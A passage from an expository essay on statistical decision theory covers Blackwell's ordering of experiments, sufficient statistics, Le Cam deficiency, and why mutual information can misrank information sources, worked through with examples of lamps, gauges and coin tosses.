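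0.6g₁ + 0.3g₂ + 0.1g₃ = 0.75 and 0.1g₁ + 0.3g₂ + 0.6g₃ = 0.25.

Subtracting gives g₁ − g₃ = 1. Since both are probabilities, g₁ = 1 and g₃ = 0, which gives g₂ = ½. The coin toss is therefore the only garbling that works. In the opposite direction, let c and d be the probabilities of reporting M's "left" after N's left and right. The equations 0.75c + 0.25d = 0.6 and 0.25c + 0.75d = 0.1 have the single solution c = 0.85 and d = −0.15. A probability can't be negative, so M is not a garbling of N. When a linear program of this kind has no solution, the software can return a set of coefficients that proves it. These coefficients are the utilities of a decision problem in which F is worth more than E, as in the separating hyperplane argument.

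With three states, the two-state tests can miss failures. Two instruments, adapted from Bertschinger and Rauh, are used on the machine with three equally likely faults from the previous section. The first displays the name of the fault half the time and is otherwise blank. The second always displays the name of one of the two faults the machine does not have, chosen at random. The owner of the first cannot imitate the second, because after a blank any fault he named might be the actual one, which the second never displays. In the linear program, every entry in the row for "blank" has to be zero, so the row cannot sum to 1.

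The difference matters when each repair fails against one fault. The second instrument rules out one fault, so the mechanic can pick the repair that fails only against that fault, and he never loses. The first leaves him choosing blindly half the time, so he loses ½ × ⅓ = 1/6 on average. Yet Bertschinger and Rauh show that the first instrument is at least as good in every choice between two actions.

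### As many observations as states

The linear program has an explicit solution in one class of cases. Liu's preprint *Blackwell Boundaries* (September 2026) treats a source E with n observations, where n is the number of states. State 0 is a reference state in which every observation of E and F has positive probability. Dividing an observation's probability in each other state by its probability in state 0 gives n − 1 ratios, which locate the observation as a point in n − 1 dimensions. Liu assumes that E's n points form a simplex, which is a line segment for two states, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four.

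Every point of the space can then be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of the simplex's corners, with weights that sum to 1. These weights are the point's barycentric coordinates. They are all non-negative if the point lies in the simplex, and at least one is negative otherwise. Liu's criterion is that **E ranks at least as high as F if and only if every observation of F has non-negative barycentric coordinates with respect to E's simplex**.

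The proof is short. If a garbling g exists, the numbers E(x | 0) g(y | x) / F(y | 0) are non-negative, sum to 1 over x, and combine E's points into F's point for y. Since only one set of weights can do that, they are the coordinates. Conversely, if all the coordinates λₓ(y) are non-negative, the garbling is

g(y | x) = F(y | 0) λₓ(y) / E(x | 0).

Its rows sum to 1 because both experiments' points have the same average when weighted by their probabilities in state 0. Every ratio is 1 at that average.

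The mechanic's faulty lamp, which shows the right colour with probability 0.8, has two possible observations for two states. With the even state as reference, its ratios are 0.2 / 0.8 = ¼ for green and 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 for red. N's ratios, ⅓ and 3, lie between them, so the lamp ranks above N. The coordinate of N's "left" with respect to green is (4 − ⅓) / (4 − ¼) = 44/45, and the formula gives g = 0.75 × (44/45) / 0.8 = 11/12. The mechanic therefore reproduces N by misreporting the lamp's colour one time in twelve.

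M's ratios are 1/6, 1 and 6. Two of them lie outside the lamp's range, so the lamp does not rank above M. The lamp's ratios lie inside M's range, but this is not enough to rank M above the lamp, because M has three possible observations for two states. The lamp is right about the state 80 per cent of the time and M only 75 per cent, so M does not rank above the lamp either. The lamp is better for guessing the state, but it has no value for the bet at four to one, because a green light raises the probability of state 1 only to 0.8, where the bet breaks even.

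### Most pairs have no ranking

The Blackwell order is partial. In a typical pair of experiments, like the lamp and M, neither is better for every decision. Any single score for experiments, such as mutual information, ranks even these pairs, although decision-makers disagree about which experiment is better.

How often a ranking exists depends on the number of states. For example, with two states, a gauge that points only left or right has some probability a of pointing left in one state and b in the other. Its garblings, plotted as points in a unit square, fill a parallelogram of area |a − b|. If all the probabilities are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, this area is 1/3 on average. Each of two such gauges therefore has a one in three chance of ranking above the other, so two thirds of pairs have a ranking. With three states, each gauge is a point in a cube, but its garblings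 fill a flat parallelogram, which has no volume, so the chance that one randomly drawn gauge is a garbling of another is zero.

Blackwell ended his 1951 paper with an example of this. A gauge points left with probabilities 0, ½ and 1 in three states. It ranks above another two-way gauge only if the other's probability in the second state is exactly the average of its probabilities in the first and third. It therefore does not rank above a gauge with probabilities ½ − ε, ½ and ½ + 2ε, even when ε is so small that this second gauge is almost useless. If the states are equally likely, for example, the weak gauge is better for a bet that pays 2 in the second state and loses 1 in the others. Both readings of the strong gauge leave the second state with a probability of 1/3, where the bet breaks even, so the gauge is worth nothing to the bettor. A bettor who uses the weak gauge and bets only when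 it points right gains ⅓ × [2 × ½ − (½ + ε) − (½ − 2ε)] = ε/3 on average.

Even with two states and ordinary evidence, it can also happen that neither of two sources is better for every decision. In an invented example from de Oliveira and colleagues, half of a group of patients have Covid and half have flu. Ninety per cent of the Covid patients and 50 per cent of the flu patients have a cough, while 50 per cent of the Covid patients and 90 per cent of the flu patients have a fever. A treatment is worth 30 to a Covid patient and −20 to a flu patient. A doctor who checks only for a cough can treat those who have one and gain ½ × (0.9 × 30 − 0.5 × 20) = 8.5 per patient. One who checks only for a fever can treat those without one and gain ½ × (0.5 × 30 − 0.1 × 20) = 6.5. If the treatment is instead worth 30 to a flu patient and −20 to a Covid patient, checking for a fever is better, because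 treating those with a fever gains 8.5 per patient and treating those without a cough gains 6.5.

Even when neither of two sources ranks above the other, a third may rank above both. With two states, there is always a least informative experiment that ranks above both, and its polygon is the smallest convex polygon containing those of the two sources. For cough and fever, this experiment has three observations, with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for Covid and 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 for flu. Merging the first two observations gives the cough test, and merging the last two gives the fever test. Bertschinger and Rauh prove that with three or more states, there may be no least informative experiment that ranks above both sources.

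Two sources can be ranked when one is a degraded version of the other, with fewer readings or more noise, but the degradation is not always obvious. Blackwell considers two traits whose frequencies in a population are known. Suppose that 10 per cent of people have the first and 40 per cent the second. An investigator wants to know whether the traits are independent, in which case 4 per cent of people have both, or associated, in which case 8 per cent do. If he examines people with the rarer trait, each has the other trait with probability 0.4 if the traits are independent and 0.8 if they are associated. If he examines people with the more common trait, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2. He could simulate the second set of findings from the first by reporting each positive as positive with probability ¼ and everything else as negative. Blackwell shows in general that the investigator should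 sample from the rarest of the four groups, those with and without each trait, whatever decision depends on the answer, and that this holds for a sample of any fixed size.

A lower-ranked source can still add value for someone who has both. The ranking depends only on each experiment's own table, but, as Börgers points out, redundancy depends on how the two sets of observations occur together. For example, the lamp ranks above N, and each alone is worth nothing for the bet at four to one. If their errors are independent, a green light together with N's "left" has probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 in state 1 and 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 in state 2. A mechanic who bets only when both indicate state 1 gains ½ × (0.6 − 4 × 0.05) = 0.2 on average.

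## What must be kept when any decision may come?

The mechanic now has to write his note before he learns which decision it will serve. His note T is a function of the observation X, so it is a garbling of X and can never be more useful than X. By Blackwell's theorem, T is as good as X for every decision exactly when X is also a garbling of T. In that case, someone who has only the note can simulate an observation with the same probabilities as X in every state.

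For example, let the state be a coin's unknown probability of heads, θ, and let the observation be ten independent tosses. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences but only 11 possible numbers of heads. A sequence with k heads has probability θᵏ(1 − θ)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, whatever the order. So given four heads, each of the 210 possible sequences has probability 1/210 for every value of θ. Someone who knows only that count can mark four cards "heads" and six "tails", shuffle them and lay them in a row. Whatever θ is, his row has the same distribution as the real tosses, so he can use it in any decision and expect the same loss as someone who saw the tosses.

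If all values of θ are equally likely beforehand, the 11 counts are equally likely too, and the count has an entropy of log₂ 11 = 3.46 bits. The full sequence has 8.45 bits. The other 4.99 bits describe the order of the tosses, which gives no information about θ.

The count of heads is sufficient only if θ is the same for every toss. If someone might have swapped the coin halfway through, five heads followed by five tails would suggest a swap, but the count would not show the order. Whether a statistic is sufficient therefore depends on which states are possible.

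### Four equivalent conditions

Suppose there are finitely many states and observations, and the prior gives every state a positive probability. Then each of the following conditions means that T is sufficient.

1. Given the note, the observation has the same probabilities in every state: p(x | t, s) = p(x | t).
2. The probability of each observation splits into two factors, p(x | s) = g(T(x), s) h(x), and h does not depend on the state.
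3. All observations with the same note lead to the same posterior.
4. The chain S → T → X is a Markov chain, which means that p(s | t, x) = p(s | t). Once someone has the note, the observation gives no further information about the state.

Each condition implies the next. If the first holds, the two factors are given by p(x | s) = p(t | s) p(x | t). If the second holds, the posterior after x is proportional to p(s) g(T(x), s) h(x). Since h(x) is the same for every state, it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1, and the posterior depends on x only through T(x). The posterior after a note is the average of the posteriors after the observations that share it, so if these are all equal, the note gives the same posterior as the observation. Bayes' rule gives p(x | t, s) = p(s | t, x) p(x | t) / p(s | t), which equals p(x | t) under the fourth condition. Blackwell proved a more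 general form of this last step, that a Markov chain read backwards is still a Markov chain.

The first condition is Fisher's definition, and the second is the Neyman factorisation, which is usually the easiest to check. For the coin, g is θᵏ(1 − θ)¹⁰⁻ᵏ and h is 1.

In 1949, Halmos and Savage reported that able colleagues disagreed about what a sufficient statistic was sufficient to do (Mariucci 2016, *Le Cam theory on the comparison of statistical models*). Bahadur gave an answer in 1954. Any rule r(a | x) that uses the full observation x can be replaced by a rule that uses only a sufficient statistic t. In every state, the new rule takes each action with the same probability as the original. In the finite case, it takes action a with probability Σₓ p(x | t) r(a | x). The decision-maker can follow it without knowing the state, because p(x | t) does not depend on the state.

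### The posterior is the coarsest sufficient statistic

The posterior is a function of the observation, so it is a statistic, and by the third condition it is sufficient. By the same condition, anyone with a sufficient statistic can work out the posterior. Every sufficient statistic is therefore at least as detailed as the posterior, which makes the posterior the minimal sufficient statistic. James, Mahoney and Crutchfield (2022), in *Trimming the Independent Fat*, define the minimal sufficient statistic as the one with the lowest entropy, and point out that it is unique apart from the labels on its values. There is therefore only one coarsest note when any decision may come, whereas ties could leave several when the decision was fixed in advance, as with the three faults.

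The posterior depends on the prior, but which observations share a posterior does not, as long as every state has a positive prior probability. Two observations x and x′ have the same posterior exactly when p(x | s) is the same multiple of p(x′ | s) in every state. For coin sequences with k and k′ heads, the multiple is (θ / (1 − θ))ᵏ⁻ᵏ′, which varies with θ unless k = k′. The number of heads is therefore a minimal sufficient statistic, and merging any two counts loses information about θ.

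What must be kept can change with the set of states. Suppose the coin is either fair or biased, a biased coin is equally likely to have θ = 0.2 or θ = 0.8, and all later decisions depend only on whether the coin is fair. Seven heads and three heads in ten tosses then give the same posterior probability that the coin is fair. The size of the majority is therefore enough, and it has six possible values, while the number of heads has 11. The number of heads is still sufficient but no longer minimal. If a later decision might depend on the order of the tosses, however, the order is part of the state and the full sequence must be kept.

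States can be merged in a similar way. The mechanic's lamp, for example, gives information only about parity. James and colleagues prove that replacing both variables with their minimal sufficient statistics leaves their mutual information unchanged. The lamp's 0.28 bits about the four states are therefore 0.28 bits about parity.

### Two actions are enough to reveal a loss

The majority colour of three lamp readings was enough for choosing a repair, although it does not distinguish two green readings (a probability of 0.8 that the state is even) from three (0.985). Suppose someone offers the mechanic a bet that pays 1 if the state is even and costs 9 if it is odd. The bet is worth taking only if the probability of an even state is above 0.9. If he kept the count of green readings, he bets only after three greens and gains ½ × (0.512 × 1 − 0.008 × 9) = 0.22 on average. If he kept only the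 majority colour, he never bets and gains nothing, because the probability of an even state after a green majority is 0.896.

There is a bet like this for any statistic that is not sufficient. By the third condition, such a statistic merges two observations, x₁ and x₂, with different posteriors, q₁ and q₂. Both observations must have positive probability. Posteriors are points in a space with one dimension for each state, and the flat surface halfway between q₁ and q₂ separates them. The corresponding bet pays

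u(s) = q₁(s) − q₂(s) − c, where c = ½ Σₛ [q₁(s)² − q₂(s)²],

and declining it pays 0. Let d = ½ Σₛ [q₁(s) − q₂(s)]², which is positive because the posteriors differ. Multiplying out the terms shows that the expected payoff of the bet is d after x₁ and −d after x₂. The best action is to accept after x₁ and decline after x₂, but someone who has only the note must treat both observations alike. Accepting costs him at least p(x₂) × d on average compared with the full observation, and declining costs him at least p(x₁) × d. **A statistic that loses nothing in any choice between two actions is therefore sufficient, and so it loses nothing in any decision at all.**

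Pfanzagl proved this for two states in *A characterization of sufficiency by power functions* (1974), as Jenčová explains in *Quantum hypothesis testing and sufficient subalgebras* (2008). *Comparison of quantum binary experiments* (2011) notes that the result holds for classical experiments with any number of states.

When T is a function of X, it can lose value only by merging observations with different posteriors, and a bet can detect any such merger. This argument does not apply to the two instruments for the three-fault machine, because neither instrument's reading was a function of the other's. One instrument could therefore be at least as good in every choice between two actions, yet worse when the mechanic had three repairs to choose from.

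A single decision problem can also be enough to require a sufficient statistic if it has many actions. A forecaster who states a probability and has a logarithmic loss does worse whenever a statistic merges observations with different posteriors, so a statistic that doesn't increase his expected loss must be sufficient. van Rooyen (2025) shows in *On Experiments* that an observation reduces his expected loss by its mutual information with the state. T is therefore sufficient exactly when I(S;T) = I(S;X). Liese proves in *φ-Divergences, Sufficiency, Bayes Sufficiency, and Deficiency* that, for two states, many other measures would serve as well as mutual information. Each averages a strictly convex function of the ratio of the observation's probabilities in the two states. A statistic that preserves any one of these measures is sufficient, provided the measure is finite. Bahadur (1955), in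 *A Characterization of Sufficiency*, gives conditions under which only a sufficient statistic can match the full observation in a single decision problem. Many estimation problems meet these conditions.

### How often a short summary is enough

The number of heads is a single number however often someone tosses the coin. The same is true of the average of independent measurements with normally distributed errors of known size. In both cases the probability, or probability density, of one observation has the form

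p(x | θ) = h(x) exp[η₁(θ)T₁(x) + … + ηₖ(θ)Tₖ(x) − A(θ)].

Distributions of this form make up an exponential family. For a coin, with x = 1 for heads and 0 for tails, T₁(x) is x and η₁(θ) is ln(θ / (1 − θ)). Multiplying the formulas for n independent observations adds their exponents, so the part that depends on θ contains the data only as k sums, one for each Tᵢ. By the factorisation, these k sums are sufficient for any n.

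The Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem is the converse. *Generalized Fisher-Darmois-Koopman-Pitman Theorem and Rao-Blackwell Type Estimators for Power-Law Distributions* (2022) states that, under certain regularity conditions, a fixed number of sufficient statistics exists only for exponential families. Darmois published a version in French in 1935, about a year before Pitman and Koopman.

One condition is that the range of possible observations does not depend on θ. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) points out that Jeffreys omitted this condition, although his own book contained a counterexample, the uniform distribution. If n measurements are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and an unknown θ, their joint density is 1/θⁿ when the largest is at most θ, and zero otherwise. The largest measurement is therefore sufficient, although the uniform distributions on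 this range are not an exponential family. *A New Look at the Classical Estimation Problem* (2026) includes the condition and calls a fixed sufficient statistic a demanding requirement that few families meet.

Measurements whose errors have a Cauchy distribution, which produces far more extreme values than the normal, do not belong to an exponential family. The density of one measurement is proportional to 1 / (1 + (x − θ)²). For n measurements, the product of the denominators is a polynomial in θ, and the real parts of its complex roots are the measured values. Two samples therefore support the same posterior only if they contain the same values, so only their order can be discarded. *Summary Statistics in Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2015) concludes that, outside exponential families, statisticians who estimate posteriors by comparing summaries of real and simulated data should not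 expect to find a short summary that loses nothing.

Even a fixed number of statistics can take more bits to record as the sample grows. If all values of θ are equally likely beforehand, the number of heads has an entropy of 3.46 bits after ten tosses and almost 10 bits after a thousand.

### When the task arrives after the note

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth uses the same reasoning to argue that some regulators must contain a model of their system. A regulator receives an observation, stores something about it, then learns which task it faces and acts. Wentworth assumes that the regulator acts optimally and stores no more information than it needs to do so. He also assumes that, for any two different posteriors, the best action differs in at least one possible task.

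If two observations lead to the same posterior, the same actions are best for both in every task, so a regulator that stores as little as possible does not distinguish them. If their posteriors differ, some task requires different actions, so the regulator must distinguish them. Its memory is therefore equivalent to the posterior, whatever code it uses.

The mechanic faces this situation if he sees the machine's state before he learns whether he must repair it or order a part.

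| State | Repair | Part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | first |
| 1 | B | first |
| 2 | A | second |
| 3 | B | second |

No two states agree in both columns, so he has to store the state itself. Since he knows the state with certainty, this is equivalent to storing the posterior.

These two tasks are rich enough only because he sees the state exactly. Suppose instead that he can see whether the state is 0–1 or 2–3, but has to judge parity from three readings of the lamp. There are four possible counts of green lights for each pair of states, which gives eight posteriors. For the two tasks he needs to record only the pair and the majority colour, which takes four notes. These are the fewest that let him act optimally, but they don't record the full posterior. If he might also be offered bets that break even when the probability of an even state is 0.1 or 0.9, he would need all eight notes.

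**The conclusion therefore depends mainly on the assumption about rich tasks.** Minimal storage only rules out keeping unnecessary detail, such as the order of the colours. By the two-action argument, the tasks can all be simple bets, but for every pair of posteriors that could arise, at least one bet must separate the two.

Wentworth also assumes that only one way of acting is optimal, and claims the conclusion holds without this assumption. That is true only if "the best action differs" means that, in some task, the two posteriors share no best action. In the three-fault example, the sets of best actions all differed, but any two had an action in common, so a note with two values was enough for three posteriors.

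### Accepting a small loss

A statistic that is not quite sufficient may still be good enough. Le Cam measured the shortfall by how well someone who has only the statistic can make up the full observation. First, the total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is ½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no outcomes in common. The deficiency of T relative to X is then

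δ(T, X) = min over g of maxₛ TV(gT(s), X(s)),

where g is a rule for making up an observation from the note, gT(s) is the distribution of the made-up observation in state s, and X(s) is the distribution of the real one. The deficiency is zero exactly when T is sufficient.

Deficiency limits how much the expected loss can rise in any decision when T replaces X. Any rule for acting on X can be applied to the made-up observation instead. If losses lie between 0 and 1, changing the observation's distribution by a total variation distance of δ changes the expected loss by at most δ. So for every rule that uses X, some rule that uses T has an expected loss at most δ(T, X) higher in every state. Mariucci also gives the converse, which Le Cam proved in 1964, that no smaller number has this property for all decisions. If losses range over an interval of width w, the limit is w × δ(T, X).

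For the three lamp readings, let X be the number of green lights and T the majority colour. After a green majority, the mechanic's best imitation is to report three greens with probability 0.52, two with probability 0.422 and one with probability 0.058. After a red majority, the mechanic does the same with the colours swapped. In an even state, this gives the following probabilities.

| Green lights | Real | Made up |
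|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.466 |
| 2 | 0.384 | 0.384 |
| 1 | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| 0 | 0.008 | 0.054 |

The distance is 0.046, and it is the same in an odd state. Keeping only the majority colour instead of the count therefore raises the expected loss by at most 0.046 when losses lie between 0 and 1. The increase reaches this limit when the mechanic chooses between repairs A and B and the prior probability of an even state is 0.104. With the majority colour, his best choice is always repair B, which has an expected loss of 0.104. With the count, he can switch to repair A after three greens, which lowers the expected loss to 0.058. In the earlier bet, where he could win 1 or lose 9, the payoffs span 10 units, so the limit is 0.46. The actual increase was 0.22.

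The deficiency covers every prior because it uses the worst state. Van Rooyen instead averages the distance over the states using a fixed prior, which *Complementary Information Sources* (2026) describes as a different criterion. Errors add up when someone summarises a summary. If the first summary has a deficiency of 0.02 relative to the data and the second has one of 0.03 relative to the first, the second's deficiency relative to the data is at most 0.05.

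A linear program can find the deficiency when there are finitely many states and observations. In general it is hard to calculate, and Mariucci notes that statisticians mostly work with upper bounds on it. *Le Cam meets LeCun* (2014) applies the idea to deep learning, where a program may learn features from unlabelled data before anyone has chosen a task. According to the paper, features that serve any learning problem require a decoder as well as the encoder that computes them. The decoder does the same job as the rule for making up observations.

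A short summary can also have a small deficiency when no short summary is lossless. Mariucci describes Carter's method for summarizing n measurements between 0 and 1 from an unknown distribution. It divides the range into intervals and keeps only the number of measurements in each. These counts are not sufficient in general, because some decisions may depend on the exact positions. But if the density is smooth and stays above some positive minimum, and the number of intervals grows suitably with n, the deficiency tends to zero.

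## Is the source with more bits the better one?

The Blackwell order leaves most pairs of sources unranked. Mutual information gives every source a number once the prior is fixed, so a buyer could simply choose the source with more bits. That rule is safe when one source is a garbling of the other. Suppose Y is a garbling of X, so that S → X → Y is a Markov chain. The information that X and Y together carry about the state can be added up in either order:

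I(S;X) + I(S;Y|X) = I(S;Y) + I(S;X|Y).

I(S;Y|X) is the information Y adds about the state S for someone who already has X. It is zero because the noise that turns X into Y does not depend on the state. I(S;X|Y) cannot be negative, so I(S;X) ≥ I(S;Y), which is the data processing inequality. For example, with equal priors, gauge M carries 0.29 bits about the state, and its garbling N carries 0.19.

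A source can carry more bits and still be less useful. The mechanic's faulty lamp carries 0.278 bits and M carries 0.286, yet the lamp is better for guessing the state. Sources with equal numbers of bits can also differ in value. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two detectors. The first always recognises state 2 and recognises state 1 nine times in ten. The second always recognises state 1 and recognises state 2 nine times in ten. With equal priors, each carries 0.76 bits. If the right action earns 2 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, following the first detector earns an average of ½ × (0.9 × 2 + 1) = 1.4, and following the second earns ½ × (2 + 0.9) = 1.45.

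These detectors would be equally useful to someone sending messages, because he could swap the two messages before transmission. Shannon's 1958 ranking of channels allows such recoding, but a mechanic cannot swap the states of a machine. *Shannon's comparison of channels characterized by optimal decision making* (Lämmel and Shikhman, 2019) proves that with two equally likely states and two observations, no class of decision problems reproduces Shannon's ranking.

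### More bits under every prior

Comparing two sources at a single prior can mislead, because the prior can change which one carries more bits. When the machine's four states are equally likely, the lamp that shows whether the state is above 1 carries 1 bit and the faulty lamp carries 0.28 bits. If only states 0 and 1 are possible, the first lamp carries no information, while the faulty lamp still carries 0.28 bits.

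An experiment is "more capable" than another if it has at least as much mutual information with the state under every prior. *Comparison of Channels* (2016) credits Körner and Marton with this order and a stricter one, "less noisy". An experiment is less noisy than another if it carries at least as much information about any variable W that affects the observations only through the state. W can be the state itself, so a less noisy experiment is also more capable. By the data processing inequality, an experiment is less noisy than any of its garblings, so the Blackwell order is the strictest of the three. *Reverse Data-Processing Theorems and Computational Second Laws* (2016) cites a counterexample by Körner and Marton in which one experiment is less noisy than another that is not a garbling of it.

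One example compares the faulty lamp with an intermittent gauge that shows correctly whether the state is even or odd 36 per cent of the time and is otherwise blank. According to *Exact reconstruction thresholds on hypertrees over a symmetric binary alphabet* (2026), a two-colour lamp with error probability δ never carries more information than a gauge that is blank with probability 4δ(1 − δ), whatever the prior. The faulty lamp has δ = 0.2, which gives a blank probability of 0.64, so the intermittent gauge is more capable than the lamp. With equal priors the gauge carries 0.36 bits, but a guess based on it is right only 0.36 + ½ × 0.64 = 68 per cent of the time, against 80 per cent for the lamp. The gauge would rank above the lamp in the Blackwell order only if it were blank at most 40 per cent of the time. At 40 per cent, its owner could imitate the lamp by tossing a coin at each blank.

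Comparing mutual information under every prior is not enough to show which experiment is better for all decisions, because mutual information measures an experiment's value only to a forecaster with logarithmic loss. Bertschinger and Rauh showed that changing the prior has the same effect as multiplying the losses in each state by some factor. The more capable order therefore compares two experiments only on the forecaster's problem and reweighted versions of it, not on guesses or bets.

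### A source with twice the bits and no value

Rauh and colleagues give an example in which the source with fewer bits is the only useful one. The example has three states and two sources, X₁ and X₂, which occur together as follows.

| State | X₁ | X₂ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |

The states have prior probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4, with an entropy of 1.561 bits. Each source reads 0 half the time and 1 otherwise. Adding up the rows gives the posteriors.

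| Observation | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ = 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| X₁ = 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| X₂ = 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.811 |
| X₂ = 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

(The paper gives 0.415 bits for X₂ = 0, which doesn't match its table of probabilities.) The average remaining entropy is 1.25 bits with X₁ and 0.906 with X₂, so the first source carries 1.561 − 1.25 = 0.311 bits about the state, and the second carries 0.656.

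The decision-maker has two actions. Action 0 earns 1 in state 1, action 1 earns 1 in state 2, and neither earns anything otherwise. With X₁, he takes action 0 after reading 0 and action 1 after reading 1. Either way he earns 1 with probability ½, so his expected utility is ½. With X₂, his best choice after reading 0 is action 0, which earns 1 with probability ¼. After reading 1, the two actions tie, and each earns 1 with probability ½. His expected utility is ½ × ¼ + ½ × ½ = 3/8. He could earn the same 3/8 with no information by always taking action 0, so X₂ is worth nothing to him.

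Most of the bits in X₂ concern a question that does not matter here. Splitting each source's information into two parts shows this.

| | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the state is 0 | 0.05 bits | 0.55 bits |
| If it is not 0, whether it is 1 or 2 | 0.26 bits | 0.11 bits |

Both actions earn nothing in state 0, so only the second row can affect the decision. Even the 0.11 bits from X₂ are no use, because observing X₂ never makes action 1 strictly better than action 0.

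### Blurring the state before measuring it

The example also has a surprising consequence for coarse-graining, which means treating several states as one. Let f(S) merge states 0 and 1 and leave state 2 separate. X₁ reads 0 with probability 2/3 in states 0 and 1 and never in state 2, so it depends on the state only through f(S). X₂ reads 0 with probability 1 in state 0, 1/3 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. The average of 1 and 1/3 is 2/3, so X₁ behaves as X₂ would if, whenever the state was 0 or 1, a fair coin toss decided which of those two states X₂ measured.

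Blurring the state in this way cuts the instrument's information by more than half and raises its value from 3/8 to 1/2. This does not contradict Blackwell's theorem, because a garbling adds noise to the reading after the measurement, not to the state before it. In state 1, where action 0 is best, the blurring raises the probability of reading 0 from 1/3 to 2/3. It lowers that probability in state 0, but the choice of action makes no difference there.

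Someone who knew f(S) exactly could always choose the best action and would earn 5/8. Both sources carry the same 0.311 bits about f(S), and yet they differ in value. When f(S) is uncertain, it matters how a source's errors are divided between states 0 and 1, because only errors in state 1 cost anything. **A summary of the state that is enough for someone who sees it exactly may not be enough for comparing noisy sources.**

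Rauh and colleagues also claim that X₂ is more capable than X₁, but their proof covers only the prior in the example. If states 1 and 2 were equally likely and state 0 impossible, X₁ would carry 0.46 bits and X₂ only 0.19. The lamp and the intermittent gauge do not have this problem.

### Each decision has its own measure of uncertainty

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments* (1962), DeGroot proposed choosing the measure of information to suit the decision. An uncertainty function U assigns each belief q a non-negative number, and the information in an experiment is the expected fall in U from prior to posterior. If the losses are known, U(q) is the smallest expected loss achievable at belief q.

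If the best action in each state has a loss of 0, U(q) is the expected loss from not knowing the state. The expected fall in U is how much the experiment reduces that loss compared with having no information. For the choice between repairs A and B, U is the tent-shaped function from the earlier sections, and the lamp provides 0.3 units of information by this measure.

The following table applies four such measures to three instruments, with two equally likely states. Here q is the probability of state 1, and the bet wins 1 in state 1 and loses 4 in state 2.

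| Decision | U(q) | Faulty lamp | Gauge M | Intermittent gauge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the state | min(q, 1 − q) | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| State a probability, squared loss | q(1 − q) | 0.090 | 0.089 | 0.090 |
| State a probability, logarithmic loss | entropy in bits | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Accept or decline the bet | min(q, 4(1 − q)) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The lamp ranks first for guessing and last for the bet. The bettor is most uncertain at q = 0.8, where the bet breaks even, so a reading that moves him from 0.5 to 0.8 makes him more uncertain. Entropy and the tent, by contrast, are both highest at 0.5.

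Every function U of this kind is concave, as the tent is. Conversely, *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) shows that every concave function that is zero at certainty measures the expected loss from not knowing the state in some decision problem. For a smooth U, we can build the problem from tangent planes. Each action is a report of a belief r, and its loss in state s is the height of the plane tangent to U at r, measured where s is certain. A concave function never rises above its tangent planes, so the best report at belief q is q itself, with expected loss U(q). For U(q) = q(1 − q), the tangent at r has height (1 − r)² at q = 1 and r² at q = 0, which are the squared losses in the table. For entropy, the loss is −log r(s).

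The result needs some regularity conditions. For example, a function that is 0 at certainty and 1 at every other belief is concave, but no decision problem with finite losses produces it. *On Concave Functions over Lotteries* (Corrao, Fudenberg and Levine, 2023) points out an error in the statement of one of Frankel and Kamenica's theorems.

DeGroot's measures also give a common way to define the orders above. E ranks at least as high as F in the Blackwell order when it lowers expected uncertainty at least as much for every concave U. This is the third condition of Blackwell's theorem with the sign reversed. Feldman's *Some Properties of Bayesian Orderings of Experiments* instead fixes one U and compares experiments under every prior. Each U gives its own partial order, and entropy gives the "more capable" order.

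### When entropy is the right measure

Entropy is the right measure for a forecaster with logarithmic loss, and also for some gamblers. At fair odds, a stake on state s returns 1/p(s) times its amount if s occurs and nothing otherwise. A gambler who can bet on every state at these odds, and whose utility is the logarithm of his final wealth, does best to divide all his wealth among the states in proportion to his posterior. With equal priors and a green light from the faulty lamp, he puts 80 per cent on "even" and 20 per cent on "odd". His wealth is multiplied by 1.6 with probability 0.8 and by 0.4 with probability 0.2. The expected base-2 logarithm of that factor is 0.278, which equals the lamp's mutual information with the state. If he kept betting this way on independent machines, his wealth would grow by about 21 per cent a round in the long run.

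Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano (2013), in *Entropy and the value of information for investors*, extend this to a whole class of investors. Their result has several conditions:

- All the investors share one prior, which gives every state a positive probability.
- Their relative risk aversion does not fall as they grow richer.
- They fear ruin so much that their utility tends to minus infinity as wealth tends to zero.
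- They can always decline to invest, and no available asset has a positive expected return under the prior.

A source is rejected at a given price and level of wealth if all these investors would refuse it, whatever assets were on offer. One source dominates another if the second is rejected at every price and level of wealth where the first is. Cabrales and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when the first source has at least as much mutual information with the state as the second, so any two sources can be ranked.

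The proof depends on the investor with logarithmic utility, the least risk-averse member of the class. If he has access to every permitted asset, no other member will pay more for information than he will. A source with I bits raises the expected base-2 logarithm of his wealth by I, so he will pay up to a fraction 1 − 2⁻ᴵ of his wealth for it. This is 17.5 per cent for the faulty lamp and 22 per cent for the intermittent gauge.

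The theorem therefore ranks sources by the most that anyone in the class would pay, and individual investors may disagree with the ranking. Suppose an investor who meets all the conditions has logarithmic utility and can bet on "even" or "odd" only at even odds, with a stake of at most half his initial wealth. The cap does not change the most he would pay for the lamp, since he would not want to stake more, but it limits what he can gain when the intermittent gauge shows him the answer. He would pay up to 17.5 per cent of his wealth for the lamp and only 15.4 per cent for the gauge, although the gauge has more bits.

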